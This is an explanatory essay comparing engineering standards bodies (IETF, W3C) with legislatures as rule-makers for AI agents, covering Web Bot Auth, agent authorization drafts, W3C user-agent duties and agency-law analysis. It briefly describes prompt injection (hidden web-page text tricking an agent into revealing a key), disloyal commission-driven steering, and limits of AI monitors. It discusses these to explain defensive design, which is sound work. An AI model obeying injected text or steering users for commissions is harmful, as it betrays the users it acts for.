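# Engineering standards bodies and legislatures as makers of rules for AI agents

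## How engineering bodies and legislatures make rules

Two kinds of institution write rules for what AI agents may do on the internet. Engineering bodies publish technical standards, which software makers adopt by choice. Legislatures pass binding statutes, which regulators and courts enforce. The main engineering bodies in this field are the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open organisation that writes the internet's core protocols, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership organisation that writes the standards behind web pages and browsers. Neither can fine a company or order it to stop doing something.

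An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for someone by acting on other systems. A chatbot is an agent if it opens a railway's website, picks a seat and pays, but not if it only answers a question about trains from its own model. Engineers who want the IETF to work on the subject similarly define an agent as autonomous software that relies on AI models to do a particular job and can make decisions and take actions for a human user or another agent. Their definition is in the draft charter in *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), the IETF's slides for a meeting in Vienna.

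Agent conduct is what an agent does to others, such as fetching pages, identifying itself or failing to, spending money, opening accounts, and disclosing or withholding facts. It does not include how the model reasons before it acts. W3C's *Agent-to-Web Framework (A2WF) Community Group* (2026) lists conduct of this sort, including filling in forms, booking appointments, adding items to carts and submitting orders.

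### From Internet-Draft to RFC

The IETF's procedures are based on two documents from the 1990s. *Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996) sets out the stages a standard passes through, and *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Bradner, 1998) sets out how the groups that write standards should run. The IETF has amended both several times, and its *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* group is merging the amendments into two successor documents. In July 2026 one was in last call and the other was still under discussion. The main steps are the same in the old and new documents.

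An IETF rule usually begins as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit. It has no official standing, and it expires after six months unless someone revises or replaces it. It may become a standard or, in the words of *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), "sink from sight". Newcomers often mistake drafts for IETF policy, because a proposal one engineer wrote in a weekend has the same label and layout as a text a group has worked on for years. Readers can tell them apart by the file name, which normally begins with "draft-ietf" for a working group's draft and with "draft" and some form of the author's name for an individual's.

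If no existing IETF working group covers a subject, any individual can ask for a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session, a meeting that tests whether the IETF should form one. An area director, one of the people who manage the IETF's subject areas, decides whether to grant the session and may first want to see an open mailing list, a draft charter or a published Internet-Draft. Salz (2026) explains in *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* that a topic normally gets one BoF, two in unusual circumstances, and never three.

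The IETF's agentproto meeting in Vienna on 23 July 2026 was a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session. The chairs had told participants that they were there to decide whether to charter a group, not to design protocols. The agenda for the two-hour slot gave the proponents 42 minutes to present, followed by 25 minutes for open discussion and 18 for questions to the room. The chairs planned to ask whether people understood the problem and thought it solvable, whether the IETF was the right place for it, whether the proposed scope and deliverables were correct, whether a group should form, and who would help write or review the drafts.

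If the answers are favourable, the next step is a charter, which Salz describes as a contract between the working group and the IETF. The prospective chair and the area director negotiate the text, and the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees the internet's overall design, reviews it. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up of the area directors and the IETF chair, may approve the charter, ask for changes or decline. The review takes at least a week in private and at least another week in public. The IESG considers, among other things, whether interest extends beyond a single vendor, whether the IETF can influence the technology, and whether the proponents merely want the IETF to "bless" something they have already built elsewhere. Salz's rough head count is four or five people to run the group and another one or two dozen who will attend and contribute.

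The charter sets what the group may decide. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* group, for instance, is chartered to standardise ways for people to state how AI developers may collect and process their content. It must produce a vocabulary for these preferences, a way to attach them to content, and a method for reconciling conflicting statements. The charter excludes technical enforcement of the preferences and auditing of AI training. If a participant proposes either one, the chair can set the proposal aside as out of scope, however many people support it. To consider the proposal, the group would need a new charter, which the IESG would have to approve.

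The group does most of its work on a public mailing list with a permanent archive. The IETF has no members. Anyone may take part, and participants speak as individual engineers rather than as delegates of their employers. A group may adopt an Internet-Draft as the basis for its work, which commits it to the topic but not to everything in the draft. An editor then changes the text as the group directs. Groups also meet in person, but any decision made there on something not yet discussed on the mailing list must be reviewed on the list.

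When the chair believes the text is finished, they issue a working group last call, normally of two weeks, for any remaining objections. The document then goes to the IESG, which announces a second last call to the whole IETF. Anybody may comment during this call, which lasts at least two weeks, or at least four if the proposal did not come from a working group. The IESG can accept the document, accept it with a different status from the one the group wanted, ask for changes, or reject it with specific reasons.

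The RFC Editor then publishes an approved document as an RFC, a name that once stood for "request for comments". Some RFCs are not standards but informational or experimental documents, or Best Current Practices, which give guidance on operations or on the IETF's own procedures. A new standard enters the series as a Proposed Standard, for which the IESG does not usually require working software. To become an Internet Standard, it must spend at least six months at that level and have at least two independent implementations that work together and are in wide use. Adoption is voluntary at both levels.

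Anyone who thinks that a group has ignored their views or made a serious technical mistake can appeal, first to the chair, then to the area director, then to the IESG as a whole, and finally to the IAB. The IAB's ruling is final on technical merit and on whether the group followed the process. The board of trustees of the Internet Society, the IETF's parent organisation, hears further appeals, but only on complaints that the procedures themselves are unfair or inadequate. An appellant has two months after the decision becomes public. Under IAB (2026) guidance, an appeal must identify the decision, the grounds and the remedy sought. The IAB can annul an IESG decision but cannot replace it with its own.

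### Rough consensus

At every stage of this path, the working group decides by rough consensus. It must answer objections but need not persuade everyone, and it does not decide by vote. The idea goes back to a 1992 talk in which the internet engineer David Clark rejected "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code". The standard explanation is *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), an informational RFC that guides chairs but does not bind them.

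The IETF avoids voting partly because it has no membership, and so no list of people entitled to vote. Any company could enrol its staff just before a vote. Resnick also writes that, in the IETF's experience, voting leads people to game the system and ignore important minority views, which results in worse technology.

At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people in favour of an option to hum, then those against. This gives a rough idea of where support lies without seeming like an official count, as a show of hands does. Resnick insists that a hum should start a discussion, not end one. If option A gets the louder hum, the chair should then ask the people who dislike A what is wrong with it. He also warns that the wording and even the order of the questions can change the result a good deal.

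Rough consensus depends on whether the group has dealt with the objections. Resnick imagines a group of more than a hundred active participants who are ready to publish a protocol. A few of them object that it will congest the network because it has no mechanism for slowing down when traffic builds up. Nobody replies, and at last call a hundred people write in to say that the document is ready. On Resnick's account, the group does not have even rough consensus, because the congestion problem is still open and the messages of support do not address it. If the group had examined the problem and concluded, with reasons, that a fix was not worth making, the chair could have declared rough consensus even if the few still objected.

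The same reasoning applies when objectors are in the majority. In Resnick's reverse case, half a dozen experts choose a well-tested algorithm over a more elegant one that a colleague prefers, and they explain why. The colleague then recruits a hundred people, mostly from the same company and some from sales and marketing, to post messages supporting the elegant version. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. Resnick would let the chair declare rough consensus with five in favour and a hundred against, though he concedes that this is the hardest call a chair could face and that an appeal would be very difficult to resolve.

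Rough consensus in an IETF working group depends on the chair's judgement of when the group has dealt with an objection. Under Bradner's 1998 rules, 51 per cent of a group is not rough consensus and 99 per cent is more than rough consensus. *Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from August, would delete those figures. It would require that a decision fall within the group's authority, that it have substantial support among those who engaged with the question, and that the group have addressed every objection. A group addresses an objection by changing the proposal or by persuading the objector to drop it. If neither happens, the chair may find that the objection has no bearing on the merits, or that it identifies a real problem but the alternatives are worse. After a full discussion, a chair who makes either finding must state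 the reasons.

Nottingham and Resnick also note how their rule differs from the one used at formal standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, and European standardisation law reproduces this wording. An IETF chair can find that a well-founded objection is outweighed even if the objector maintains it, whereas under the ISO definition there would be no consensus.

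### The W3C's route to a Recommendation

Unlike the IETF, the W3C has member organisations, mostly companies, universities and public bodies, which pay an annual fee. Each appoints a representative to an Advisory Committee, and the W3C's staff, known as the Team, run the process. Under W3C's *Process Document* (2023), the Team works with members to draft the charter of a new working group, and the members then review it. The current edition, introduced on 18 August 2025 (W3C, 2025), adds a "charter refinement" phase, in which the drafters must deal with comments before the formal review begins. Working groups consist mainly of members' employees and some outside experts the W3C invites.

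The W3C calls its standards Recommendations. *Process 2025* (Daoust, 2025) describes the stages a standard goes through. A group publishes a First Public Working Draft with the Team's approval, then revises it in further working drafts without needing approval again. When the design is stable, the group asks the Team to approve a Candidate Recommendation, the version that developers build and test. The Advisory Committee reviews that version, and if the review goes well, the W3C publishes the Recommendation. Until 2025, a Proposed Recommendation came between the Candidate Recommendation and the Recommendation, but the W3C dropped it to save administrative steps. At certain points in the process, companies may exclude particular patents from the royalty-free licence that the W3C's patent policy otherwise requires of them.

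At each of these steps the W3C looks for consensus, and a person or organisation that cannot accept a decision may file a formal objection. Under W3C guidance, a member of the Team (the W3C's staff) then has 90 days to investigate and mediate, looking for a solution that nobody objects to. If that fails, the Team writes a report, which may recommend an outcome, and passes the case to the W3C Council. The Council is drawn from the Team and two standing committees, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group, and it votes if its members cannot reach consensus. It can sustain the objection, which cancels the decision, or overrule it, and it publishes its reasons either way. The objector has to make the case, so a complaint that something is "bad for privacy", with no explanation of how, will probably fail.

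The Council is fairly new, and the W3C previously divided this work between the Director, the Technical Architecture Group and the Advisory Board. The Council has since overruled an objection to the Digital Credentials specification, which concerned a reference to an ISO standard, and upheld one against a plan to declare the Vibration API obsolete. In a dispute over the charter of a group on private advertising technology, it voted to delegate the decision to the W3C's chief executive. Advisory Committee representatives can appeal some decisions to a vote of the membership.

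Much of what appears on the W3C's website has not gone through this process. Anyone with a free account can join a community group, and starting one takes only a proposal and a few supporters. In March 2026, Wolfgang Wimmer proposed the A2WF group, which aims to let websites publish machine-readable policies for AI agents. It began with five supporters, including him. The group can publish specifications, but W3C members did not review its charter, the Advisory Committee does not review its documents, and the W3C states that hosting the group implies no endorsement. A community group's specification can become a W3C standard only if a chartered working group takes it up and carries it through the stages to Recommendation.

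### The path of a statute

A statute begins as a bill. In the United States, a member of Congress introduces it, a committee may rewrite it, and both chambers must pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes it, and a two-thirds vote in each chamber overrides a veto. In the European Union, the Commission, the union's executive, normally proposes legislation, and the elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers must both agree on the text. Members of the public can write to legislators, vote them out and testify at hearings, but they have no right to take part in the drafting. Legislators decide by vote, so a minority can lose even if it has an excellent argument that nobody has answered.

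Most statutes leave details to a regulator. Depending on its powers, the regulator may write more specific rules, investigate, order a company to change what it does, and impose fines or ask a court for them. A federal agency in the United States must usually publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before making it final. Courts settle what a statute's words mean in a particular case, and they can set aside a regulator's decision that exceeds its powers. They can also strike down a statute that conflicts with a constitution or, in the EU, with the treaties. Otherwise, only the legislature can change the statute's text.

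A code of practice falls between a voluntary standard and a statute. The statute provides for the code, and companies may sign it to show how they meet their duties under the statute. A company that does not sign still has the same duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. A company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers.

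| Process | Who may take part | How participants decide | What binds | Who can overturn the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF standard | Anyone, as an individual | Rough consensus in the working group, then approval by the IESG | Nothing in law; adoption is voluntary | The IESG and then the IAB, on appeal; the Internet Society's trustees only where the procedures themselves are at fault |
| W3C Recommendation | Member organisations and invited experts; outsiders can comment | Consensus in the working group, then review by the Advisory Committee | Nothing in law; adoption is voluntary, though participants take on patent commitments | The W3C Council, on a formal objection; the members, in an appeal vote |
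| Statute | Legislators; the public elects and lobbies them | Majority vote | The statute, on everyone within its scope | Courts; a later legislature |
| Code of practice or harmonised standard | For a code, those whom the responsible authority admits to the drafting; for a harmonised standard, participants in the European standards organisations | Drafting under an authority's supervision for a code; consensus and formal approval for a harmonised standard | The underlying statute; signing the code or following the standard is optional | The authority that recognises the document, by withdrawing recognition; courts |

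## The case for engineering bodies, and what they are writing for agents

People who want the IETF and the W3C to write the rules for agents tend to see voluntary adoption as a merit. They start from David Clark's line about "rough consensus and running code", from a talk he gave at an IETF meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in July 1992. The Internet Architecture Board had just recommended basing the internet's next core protocol on a rival design from ISO, and many of the engineers who ran the network were in revolt because they thought the board had no business deciding this for them. Clark's slogan was primarily a claim that the people who would have to build the protocol should decide, based on software that already worked.

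Running code tests the text of a standard. If two programmers who have never met write software from the same text and their programs cannot communicate, the text is ambiguous or wrong somewhere, and the working group can fix it before many people rely on it. Legislatures have no close equivalent. They usually learn what an unclear clause means when a court interprets it, perhaps years after the act took effect. But the test only shows whether programs work together, and a protocol could pass it while treating half the people it affects unfairly.

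The network also needs one specification. An agent run by a company in California may visit a shop in Brazil that has never heard of it, and the two have to understand each other without any prior arrangement. If every country or large AI company chose its own format, the shop would have to support them all. The IETF's article *Agentic AI communications* (January 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for restaurants in Shenzhen and then wants it to book a table. The chatbot has to find the booking company's agent, learn what that agent can do, pass on some of the user's details and perhaps pay, and the user must be able to cancel the task. The article argues that the exchange between the two agents needs a standard because they belong to different organisations, while the conversation between the user and the chatbot mostly doesn't need one.

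The author, giving a personal opinion, expects work done at a body like the IETF to reach further than one vendor's work, because people with many different uses in mind contribute to it. The article does not compare standards bodies with legislatures. A side meeting that the author and Jonathan Rosenberg held at the IETF's Montreal meeting drew 125 people in the room and about as many online. W3C's AI Agent Protocol Community Group makes a similar case. Its members want open protocols that let agents find, identify and work with one another across the web, and they invite regulators to join them.

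Expertise is a better argument against legislatures. The engineers who write these documents often run the systems that will have to implement them. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a way for agents to identify themselves to websites. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, and Major works at Google. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) covers how an agent proves whose authority it has. The six people who wrote it come from Defakto Security, Amazon's cloud business, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. Few legislative committees could assemble as much knowledge of how logins fail and how attackers steal credentials. These companies also sell products that the rules will affect, which is a reason for some caution about what they will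 agree to.

The last argument for engineering bodies is adoption. In 2012 the IETF, the W3C and three other organisations issued a joint statement of principles, according to which the market determines whether a standard succeeds. On this view nobody has to implement a bad standard, so wide use is evidence of a good one. The best example in this field is OAuth, the IETF standard that lets someone give an application limited access to an account without handing over the password. The identity consultant Heather Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, notes that it is nearly two decades old and is probably what people are using most of the time when they sign in to one service through another. But OAuth was useful to the companies that adopted it. Adoption is a much weaker test of a rule that burdens the adopter and benefits somebody else. A standard that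 required agents to slow down on small websites might be excellent even if no agent operator chose to follow it.

### Rules built into the design

A further argument comes from two American law professors. Joel Reidenberg's 1998 article *Lex Informatica* described how a network's technical design sets rules for its users, much as a legal system does, and Lawrence Lessig's book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) made the idea famous. Law mostly works after the act, through punishment and the fear of it, while design works before or during the act by making some things impossible or not worth doing. One of Lessig's examples was car radio theft. A state can try to reduce it with longer prison sentences, or manufacturers can make radios that work in only one car, so there is little point in stealing them.

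This argument applies rather well to agents. The threat of a fine may make a company more careful, but it can't prevent harm when the company's agent misreads an instruction or obeys a malicious web page, as a technical limit can. Kasselman and colleagues, for example, would forbid the language model inside an agent from accessing the agent's credentials. An attacker could still attempt prompt injection, hiding text in a web page to trick the model into revealing a key, but the model would have no key to reveal. This protection does not depend on the model behaving well or on anyone discovering a leak afterwards.

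Neither professor wanted to leave the matter to engineers, however. Reidenberg urged governments to use technical design to carry out policy, and Lessig warned that whoever writes the code builds values into it, often out of public view. Their argument is a good reason to think that design controls conduct effectively, but who should choose the design is a separate question.

Design constrains an agent only if software checks what the agent does and can block it. A website's robots.txt file states which pages automated visitors may fetch, but it can't stop an agent from fetching the others. Much of the IETF's work on agents is an attempt to give websites and other services something they can check.

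### Web Bot Auth

A website that wants to treat one company's agent differently from another's must be able to tell them apart, and the usual methods are poor. Browsers and bots name themselves in a line of text called the User-Agent string, but anyone can write anything there. Sites also keep lists of IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the network. However, many agents run on rented cloud machines whose addresses belong to the cloud company. An operator could buy its own block of addresses, which is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner. Sharing a secret with each site would work for a few partners but not for the entire web.

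The IETF formed its Web Bot Auth working group in October 2025 to find something better. The charter, in the IETF's *WG Action* (2025), covers crawlers for search engines and AI training, web archivers, link checkers, and AI agents that fetch or use pages for a person. Meunier and Major's text has been a working-group document since 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's record. The scheme uses a pair of cryptographic keys. The operator signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone who has the public key can check a signature but cannot produce one.

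1. The operator publishes its public key in a directory, which is a small file at a reserved location on its own website.
2. When the agent wants a page, it signs part of its request with the private key. The signed part must include the name of the site or the full address of the page, and also the address of the operator's directory. The signature carries a creation time, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key. Meunier and Major recommend that it expire within 24 hours.
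3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the signature, a description of what the signature covers, and the directory's address.
4. The site, or a proxy that stands in front of it, fetches the directory unless it already has a recent copy. It picks out the key that matches the fingerprint and checks the signature.
5. The site decides what to do. It can admit the agent, slow it down, show it different content or turn it away. If a request arrives unsigned, the site can refuse it and ask for a signature.

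A valid signature shows only that someone who holds one of the keys at that address signed those parts of the request. The site does not know who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anybody authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another, and Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this. Their protocol is for honest operators who want sites to recognise them from one visit to the next. An operator that would rather stay anonymous can leave its requests unsigned. Most requests on the web carry no signature, so a site cannot infer anything from a missing one, not even that the visitor is a machine.

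Much of the draft deals with ways the scheme could go wrong. For example, a dishonest operator could sign a request with its own key but give a respected company's directory as the place to find that key. If the site had stored the operator's key on an earlier visit and looked keys up by fingerprint alone, it would find the key, confirm the signature and credit the request to the respected company. The company could not notice or stop this, because the site would never consult its directory. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the directory's address and the key as a pair.

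The draft has other weaknesses. If a signature covers only the site's name, anyone who observes the request can reuse the signature on a different request to that site until the signature expires. An agent can reduce this risk by also signing the page's address and the type of request, but the draft makes that optional. An operator also cannot cancel a stolen key immediately. After it removes the key from its directory, sites keep accepting the key until their stored copies of the directory expire, which can take a day with the settings in the draft's example.

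Software already in use has influenced the text. In earlier versions, the header that gives the directory's address was a plain string. It is now a labelled list in which several signers can each give an address, but some agents still send the old form. Meunier and Major let sites accept the old form, and note that sites can recognize it because only the old form begins with a quotation mark.

The charter also calls for the group to consider the burden on bots and websites and the effect on the openness of the web. If large sites admitted only signed agents with familiar names, new or small operators could struggle to gain access. The draft reduces this risk a little because an operator with a website can publish a directory without registering with anyone. A companion proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would add a card on which the operator states its agent's identity,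 purpose and expected number of requests. A site would still have to trust the operator's statement of purpose.

Web Bot Auth therefore works rather like a number plate. A site can record an agent's identity and block the agent if it has behaved badly under that identity before, but Web Bot Auth does not make agents behave well.

### How an agent shows whose authority it has

Web Bot Auth identifies the agent but not the person behind it. To let an agent open someone's calendar or spend their money, a service also needs proof that the person agreed. At the IETF, the OAuth group works on permission, and the WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) group works on the identity of running software. A draft by Kasselman and colleagues combines the two. The WIMSE group has adopted it and continues it under the name AIMS (Agent Identity Management System).

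When a user wants an agent to book a hotel through a travel company, the agent starts with a unique identifier and a short-lived credential that ties this identifier to a cryptographic key. The system that issues the credential can first check what software the agent is running and where. The agent sends the user to the travel company's authorisation server, which grants permissions. The user logs in there, so the agent never receives the password, and then sees and approves the access the agent has requested. The server returns a code, which the agent exchanges for an access token, using its own credential to prove its identity.

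The access token names the agent in one field and the user in another, so the travel company can apply rules to the combination, such as letting this agent see the user's bookings but not cancel them.

If the company's service consists of many smaller programs, it should swap the access token for a transaction token rather than pass the access token among them. A thief who found the access token in a log file could use it to start a new transaction. The transaction token is good for only one purchase at, say, 300 euros, so a thief could not use it for a different purchase or raise the amount.

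The authorisation server may also decide that a request needs the user's explicit confirmation. It can then refuse the request or ask the user directly, for instance through a notification on their phone. Kasselman and colleagues write that a user clicking "yes" in the agent's own window is not sufficient authorisation, and that the agent has to turn the click into a permission issued by the server. This rule makes sense because the service would otherwise have to rely on the agent's claim that the user had agreed.

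The OAuth group spent much of autumn 2026 considering whether its older assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. One of these assumptions concerns access tokens. As Flanagan explains, many tokens work a little like cash, because anyone who holds one can use it. An existing OAuth extension ties a token to a key, so that a thief would need both. On 14 September the group discussed a proposal to do the same with HTTP Message Signatures, the technique Web Bot Auth relies on.

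Another assumption is about what the identifier refers to. At a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups during the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, participants discussed how OAuth has never precisely distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it (Flanagan 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). This distinction matters more once an agent can create subagents to do part of a job. A hotel that receives a booking from a subagent may need to know which product it is, which copy, which agent created it, or none of these.

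The scheme's weakest point is the step before it starts, when software has to turn an instruction in ordinary language, such as "find me somewhere quiet near the conference", into a list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues leave this step out of their specification. An agent can therefore hold a valid token, stay within its limits and still book a hotel that the user would never have chosen.

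When that happens, somebody will want to reconstruct the events. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (May 2026), Mirja Kühlewind, with Henk Birkholz and Pam Dingle, asked the IETF for a session on the subject. They argued that existing logs and permission systems each record only part of what happened. No common format connects the user's request, the chain of agents that handled it, the permissions in force at each moment and the final action, especially when these are spread across different organisations. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), the draft behind the request, gives both regulatory requirements and users' trust as reasons for such a format.

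The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, but AUDIT got a BoF at the San Francisco meeting. The agenda for the 90-minute session ruled out presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter. In three short talks on uses, Jonathan Rosenberg covered end users, Warren Kumari covered companies that provision cloud services, and Nick Steele covered the auditing of audio and text. Kühlewind's slot covered privacy and the difference between logging and auditing.

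### What software owes its user

The W3C's main contribution is a document on web user agents, which are software that deals with websites on someone's behalf. Its Technical Architecture Group, which looks after the overall design of the web, published the first version, W3C's *Web User Agents* (2025), in November 2025 and a revision, W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026), in August 2026. The definition covers browsers and AI systems that summarise pages or act on websites for a user, so it includes the agent that books the hotel.

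The architecture group holds that such software owes its user protection, honesty and loyalty. Protection includes keeping web pages from interfering with the user's computer, limiting how far sites can track the user, and helping the user avoid deception. To be honest, software must not lie, and if it acts automatically, it must also explain its actions and their consequences without euphemism, in terms the user can understand. Software is dishonest if, for example, it persuades people to give it their account information and then quietly uses that information to target advertising.

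Loyalty means putting the user's interests ahead of everyone else's, including those of the company that made the software. The company may charge a fair price that the user agreed to beforehand. It must not make it hard to leave, for instance by preventing users from taking their passwords or browsing history with them. Of the three duties, loyalty could matter most for shopping agents. On a plain reading, an agent would breach it by steering its user towards a more expensive hotel because the hotel paid the agent's maker a commission.

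For now these duties have little force. The document is a draft note that the W3C and its members have not endorsed. The architecture group wants the duties to be established through community discussion and built into future standards, but it accepts that makers of user agents choose which standards to implement. Loyalty is also harder to check than a signature, because the agent ranks hotels internally, where neither the user nor the hotel can see it. Flanagan (2026), who joined the group that year, reports in *The W3C TAG Meeting in London, March 2026* that members at the meeting asked how to hold companies accountable when their internal choices depart from the duties, and which regulations the guidance should align with.

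The note also gives user agents duties only to their users, so it offers little to the owner of a small website overloaded with requests from agents that are fulfilling those duties.

The duty of protection also conflicts with identification. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that stand for a company or a role, because a key that belonged to one person would let sites track that person. Flanagan worries that the information services exchange to trust an agent could still make such tracking possible. The agent might be working for someone who needs help with websites because of a disability, or who is looking for a new job without telling their current employer. Services that could link an agent's activities to one another and to its user would learn what the person was trying to do and under what constraints, which is much more than a browsing history reveals.

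### Whether agents need new protocols at all

Some of the people doing this work doubt that agents need much that is new. Kasselman and colleagues open their draft by complaining that many efforts reinvent existing mechanisms, often because the inventors do not know about them, and that this will produce systems that cannot work together. They define no new protocol and aim to show how far the existing ones go. Thomas Fossati raised a similar objection to AUDIT in May 2026, writing in the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026) that the proposal seemed to overlap a good deal with the work of WIMSE, OAuth and other groups.

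There is some evidence for the complaint. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, sorted through the competing proposals on permission for agents and found two, developed independently, that are both called AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards organisation. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. But Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect.

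But existing protocols do have specific gaps. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft from August, describes one. Suppose a user lets a travel agent spend 300 euros. The travel agent passes the job to a booking agent at another company, which passes the payment to a third. Each company should be able to reduce the spending authority it passes on but never increase it. With existing tokens, the company at the end of the chain often cannot confirm from the token that this rule was followed, and has to trust that whoever issued the token enforced the limit. Kasselman and colleagues also admit that the protocol they recommend for asking a user to confirm something on a phone fits badly when the need for confirmation arises halfway through a task.

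The two sides are closer than they sound, because both would build on OAuth. They disagree about how much remains to be built. Mirja Kühlewind and Henk Birkholz told the OAuth group that AUDIT would probably depend on the group's work on authorisation and delegation, and the only wholly new item in the AUDIT request was a data model for the records. The gaps look real, but they are probably smaller than the number of competing proposals suggests.

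Flanagan suspects that some of the trouble with agents has little to do with protocols. Standards groups have worked on authentication, delegation and accountability for decades, and agents bring back the unsolved problems at greater speed and scale. Flanagan also asks why anyone wants to identify an agent. Perhaps the most compelling reason is liability, because someone has to bear the cost if an agent exceeds its user's travel budget or buys something the user had ruled out. Other reasons are security, better service and commercial interest, and they call for different information. Knowing which software sent a request does very little to help a service decide whether to allow it, and a service can sometimes confirm that an agent has authority without learning who gave it.

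Engineers can answer that liability depends on evidence, which protocols for identity, delegation and auditing would supply. With good records, an investigator could establish what the user asked for, which agent acted and what permission it had at the time. That seems right, and it is a strong reason to develop the protocols. But if an agent overspends its budget, even a perfect record leaves open whether the user, the agent's maker or the hotel should bear the loss, and no IETF or W3C working group has the authority to decide that.

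## The case for legislation, and what the law already asks of agents

A legislature has the authority to decide whether the agent's maker, the user or the hotel must pay for the overspent budget, and its decision applies even to people who opposed it or never heard the debate. Most of the case for legislation rests on this power.

A parliament could require every operator that does business in the country to sign its agent's requests, whereas the IETF can do nothing about an operator that doesn't. Even companies that like a rule may not be able to afford to follow it until it becomes law. Suppose one maker programs its shopping agent to ignore commissions from hotels, while a rival takes the commissions and uses them to offer its agent free. The honest maker will probably lose customers, because users can't see how either agent ranks the hotels. A law banning secret commissions would remove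 that disadvantage.

Members of the US Congress have made this argument about AI companies in general. Schiff (2026) writes in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and that this failed. Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, likes the industry's own suggestion of placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but wants a statute that makes every company accept them. Representative Sara Jacobs, another California Democrat, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Legislators have an obvious interest in promoting legislation, but that doesn't weaken the point that a statute can bind unwilling companies.

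People affected by agents are also often missing from the meetings where engineers write standards. Anyone may join an IETF mailing list, but a receptionist who answers phone calls from agents is unlikely to know that the list exists. The W3C's draft duties for user agents protect only the agents' users. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, finds the same narrowness in AI safety research, which has mostly tried to make one agent serve one person reliably. He points out that an agent could do exactly what its user wants and still run an online shop that discriminates unfairly on price or buys goods that do great environmental damage. Legislators answer to the shop's customers and neighbours as well as to its owner, though they do not always listen to all of these people.

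Some questions about agents involve a conflict between one person's rights and another's. The operator of a website under attack wants to know who sent an agent, while the agent's user may want to stay anonymous. Engineers can build the system either way and explain the consequences of each design, but they have no special standing to decide how much privacy the user should give up for the website's security. A legislature can make that choice in public, subject to review by the courts.

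Kolt observed that policymakers and AI companies both have a chance to build legal infrastructure for agents while the technology is young. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects to letting the companies own or operate it, because the rule of law depends on separating the people who make and apply rules from the people those rules govern, so that nobody is a judge in their own cause. The paper proposes instead that governments register AI agents by extending their existing digital identity laws. Companies also lobby legislatures, so the separation there is incomplete, but at the IETF, employees of companies that make agents can write the rules for agents directly.

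### Why the law has to reach the people behind an agent

In law, "agent" has long meant a person who acts on behalf of another, known as the principal, as an employee does when buying supplies for a company. Agency law governs the relationship between them. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the American rules, only a human being, an organisation with legal capacity or a government body can be an agent, so software does not qualify. Kolt therefore uses agency law as an analogy, to work out which methods of controlling human agents would also work on AI agents.

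Kolt thinks most of them would not. A company can give its salespeople a share of the profits, but Kolt quotes the law professor Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's remark that "robots don't necessarily care about money". A developer could build an agent that valued its own wealth, but the agent would then have a reason to cheat its user, which is the problem agency law exists to prevent. Rewards also do little about incompetence, and Kolt thinks AI agents often do harm because they are incompetent rather than disloyal. Agents have become much more capable since he wrote, which weakens this point.

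Greater capability strengthens his point about supervision, however. People use agents to do things faster than they could themselves, and a person who checks every step loses most of that benefit. A user may also be unable to judge whether a decision, such as how to price a shop's stock, was a good one. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. Even when monitoring works well, somebody still has to act on the problems it finds.

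Punishing an agent is no easier. Fines and prison do not deter software that does not value money or freedom, and an agent has no reputation it cares about losing. Its owner can switch it off, but that may be expensive if a business depends on it.

If Kolt is right, the threat of a legal penalty can change an agent's conduct only by deterring the company that trained it, the business that deployed it or the person who used it. Standards bodies cannot impose legal penalties on any of them. But Kolt does not ask legislators to do everything. He wants visibility into what agents do, and some of the tools for that are identifiers and activity logs like those IETF participants are designing. Others have proposed that outside auditors see the code and training data of the underlying models. A statute would make the most difference here, because a company can otherwise refuse the auditors access.

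*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) faults Kolt for not explaining how engineers would put his principles into practice. It suggests that companies use agency law as soft law, meaning guidance without legal force, when they train their models. That might produce more loyal agents, but only at companies that choose to try it.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

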